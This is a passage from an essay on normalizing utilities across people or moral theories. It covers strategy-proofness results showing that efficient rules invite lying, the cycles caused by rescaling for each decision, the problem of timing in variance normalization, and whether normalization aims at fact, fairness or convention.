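| Third compromise | (0.55, 0.55) | (0.55, 0.55) | (0.55, 0.55) |

If everyone is honest, the rule must choose the first compromise in the first situation and the third compromise in the second. But Yara can produce the reports in the last column by lying in the first situation, and Xavier can produce them by lying in the second. Given those reports, an efficient rule must choose the first compromise, either alone or in a lottery with Yara's favourite or with Xavier's.

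If the rule gives Yara's favourite any chance, Yara gains by lying in the first situation, because she gets more than 0.95. If it gives none, Xavier gains by lying in the second, because he gets at least 0.6 instead of 0.55. The rule can't distinguish the two situations, so either Yara or Xavier can gain by lying.

A rule can avoid this by giving up efficiency. Under a random dictator, nobody has a reason to lie, because misreporting your favourite only makes you less likely to get it. Hylland proved that, among rules that may choose a lottery over finitely many options, this is essentially the only one that gives nobody a reason to lie. The theorem assumes a weak form of unanimity, roughly that an option wins if it is everyone's favourite. It doesn't apply when there are only two options, since a majority vote then gives nobody a reason to lie. *Strategy-Proof Cardinal Decision Schemes*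 gives a new proof of the theorem, and Dutta and colleagues (2008) later replaced a faulty step in that proof.

Zeckhauser's *Voting Systems, Honest Preferences and Pareto Optimality* (1973) shows why choosing a dictator at random can be inefficient. In his example, each of two voters has a favourite candidate whom the other likes least, and a third candidate is worth 0.9 to each on a scale from 0 to 1. A random dictator gives each voter an expected utility of 0.5, so both would prefer to elect the third candidate. If that candidate were worth only 0.1 to each, the random dictator would be efficient. The voters rank the candidates in the same order in both cases, so an efficient rule must use more than their rankings.

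Together, these results support the other half of Armstrong's claim. Any rule that works for all possible preferences over three or more options, and is efficient without being a dictatorship, will sometimes let someone gain by lying about their preferences.

A liar's gains can also be large. *Even with default points, systems remain exploitable* (Armstrong, 2013) shows that someone who knows the other party's preferences can steer Nash's solution to any option that both parties prefer to disagreement, by understating the value of every other option. With disagreement at (0, 0), Ana can get P for certain instead of a 5/8 chance of it by claiming that Q is worth −3 to her. But if both parties lie like this, they usually reach no agreement.

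*Lying in negotiations* suggests several defences that don't require a better normalization, such as finding out what the other party really wants, hiding your own preferences, and dealing with many people at once. The last two work because a lie that exploits one set of preferences may backfire against another.

### Rescaling for each decision

The friend also has to decide whether to set new scales for every decision or use the same scales throughout. We have seen someone who set new scales each time and chose B over A, C over B, and A over C. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* gives utilities for her three theories, which we can use to see where the cycle comes from.

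| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theory with 40% confidence | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Theory with 30% confidence | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Theory with 30% confidence | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Expected value on one set of scales | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.1 |

Each theory assigns the same three numbers in a different order, so if we apply any of the statistical rules to all three options at once, the theories keep equal scales. She then prefers C to B and B to A, with no cycle. Only the choice between A and C has changed. The first theory puts C 2 units above A, and the others each put A 1 unit above C, so C wins by 0.8 to 0.6 when we weight these differences by her confidence. If she sets new scales for that decision alone, the difference between A and C is the same size in every theory, and A wins by 0.6 to 0.4.

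Setting new scales for each decision also discards intensities that an agent's preferences do determine. Suppose the friend has to choose first between P and S, and then between P and Q. Ana prefers P by 1 unit on her scale in both decisions. Ben prefers the other option each time, by 1 unit on his scale in the first decision and 4 in the second. If the friend sets new scales each time, both decisions are ties. If the friend instead multiplies Ana's function by any fixed number between 1 and 4, P wins the first decision and Q wins the second. The friend can tell that Ben has more at stake in the second decision than in the first without knowing exactly how Ana's scale compares with his.

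Setting the scales only once is harder, because the average variance that MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord use depends on the prior probability of every possible decision. Suppose the friend will probably face only the choice between P, Q, R and S, but might instead have to choose which of two places Ben lives in. The places differ by 40 units for Ben, and Ana doesn't care which he gets, so the variance in that decision is 400 for Ben and 0 for Ana.

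If the prior probability of that decision is above about 1 in 800, Ben's average variance increases enough for P to win the original choice instead of Q. So the friend would need to estimate the chance of a decision that will probably never arise, and how much Ben would care about it. They would need to do the same for every other decision they might face.

Sepielli suggested using all conceivable options instead, which would avoid estimating the chance of each decision. But *Statistical normalization methods* points out that, on many moral views, how good an option is depends on which others are available. For example, saving one person might be right if the alternative is saving nobody, but wrong if you could save two people just as easily. Such a view doesn't give each conceivable option a single value to include in the variance.

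### When to set the scale

Even if we set the scales only once, we have to decide when. If we set them before we know how large the universe is, total utilitarianism may gain or lose a lot of influence, as we saw when we gave a dollar the same value for every theory. A comment about the random-dictator rule in *Best utility normalisation method to date* raised this problem, and a similar one affects any rule that uses the expected amount at stake.

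Suppose total utilitarianism has 1,000 units at stake if the universe is large and 1 unit if it is small, while a rival theory has 1 unit at stake in either case. If the chance of a large universe is 1%, total utilitarianism's expected stake is 0.01 × 1,000 + 0.99 × 1 = 10.99 units, so we divide its utilities by 10.99. If we then discover that the universe is large, total utilitarianism has about 91 times as much at stake as its rival. When both theories have everything at stake in a choice, total utilitarianism then determines what we should do unless we are more than 91 times as confident in the rival. If we instead discover that the universe is small, total utilitarianism has only about an eleventh as much at stake as the rival.

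In general, let N(x) be the amount that a theory has at stake in situation x, and let p(x) be the probability of that situation when we set the scale. We divide by the expected amount, Σ p(y)N(y), which can't be less than p(x)N(x). After we learn that we are in situation x, the amount at stake on the new scale is therefore at most

N(x) / [p(x)N(x)] = 1/p(x).

A discovery we had given a 1% probability can raise a theory's stakes to as much as 100 times what we expected. The less likely a discovery seemed when we set the scale, the more influence it can give one theory.

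In reply to the comment, Armstrong suggested dividing a theory's utilities by a different number for each possible size of the universe. He noted that total utilitarianism would then get less weight in large universes and more in small ones, and asked whether there was a better way. But dividing by 1,000 for large universes and by 1 for small ones gives a utility function for a different theory. If both sizes are equally likely, total utilitarianism recommends giving up all the utility achievable in the small universe for slightly more than 0.1% of the utility achievable in the large one. Armstrong's change would reverse this recommendation, because the two full amounts would count equally.

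We can preserve a theory's preferences about different universes only if we use the same divisor for all of them. That divisor depends on how likely we thought each universe was when we chose the divisor.

### What a normalization is for

How much these problems matter depends on why we are normalizing. *Statistical normalization methods* describes three possible aims. We might want to report a fact about how strong different agents' preferences are. We might want to be fair, and so give agents equal influence even if some have stronger preferences. Or we might think there is no fact about how strong their preferences are, and want a convention that lets us make a decision anyway.

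The paper's example of fairness is a "utility monster", a person whose preferences are so strong that they would largely determine what everyone else gets. We might reduce this person's influence while accepting that their preferences are that strong. The paper's example of a convention is range voting, in which voters score each option within fixed limits. We can use the scores without believing that the difference between the lowest and highest score means the same amount to every voter.

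A normalization meant to measure a fact shouldn't give different results after the changes in the first table. Becoming richer doesn't make Ben want Q more, and mentioning T doesn't weaken Ana's preference for P over Q. We could keep the results from changing by permanently fixing one option set, one measure and one time, but we would still need evidence that people's ranges or variances over that set are equal.

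If we set new scales for each decision, the rate at which Ana's and Ben's utilities compare would change from one decision to the next, so we can't be reporting a fact about them. People can lie about their preferences, but this doesn't show that their utilities can't be compared, just as lying about height doesn't show that heights can't be compared.

Fairness may allow the scales to change with the options, because equal influence might require different weights for different sets of options. If so, the objection to T is that Ben could suggest it to get Q. For the same reason, it seems unfair if Ana can gain influence by suggesting a second version of Q or pretending not to like R, or if Ben can gain influence by becoming richer.

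Fairness can also conflict with what we know about people's interests. When one child's life was at stake and four others stood to lose a toy, giving all five equal influence over the available options led to the wrong decision. When the parties are moral theories in one person's mind, lying is not a problem because there are no reports to falsify, but it is also less clear that anyone is being treated unfairly.

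A convention needs to be usable, and people need reasons to accept it and keep to it. We can't criticize it just because we could have chosen another. Cycles are a serious problem because, like intransitive preferences, they can cost people money. Requiring probabilities for decisions that nobody has thought of is also a serious problem. People can solve the timing problem by agreeing on a date in advance, but whoever loses influence after a discovery will want to set the scales again.

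Ana and Ben might agree to use the zero–one rule or variance normalization if neither knew what the options would be. Once they have seen the table, Ana has a reason to argue for the zero–one rule and Ben for variance normalization.
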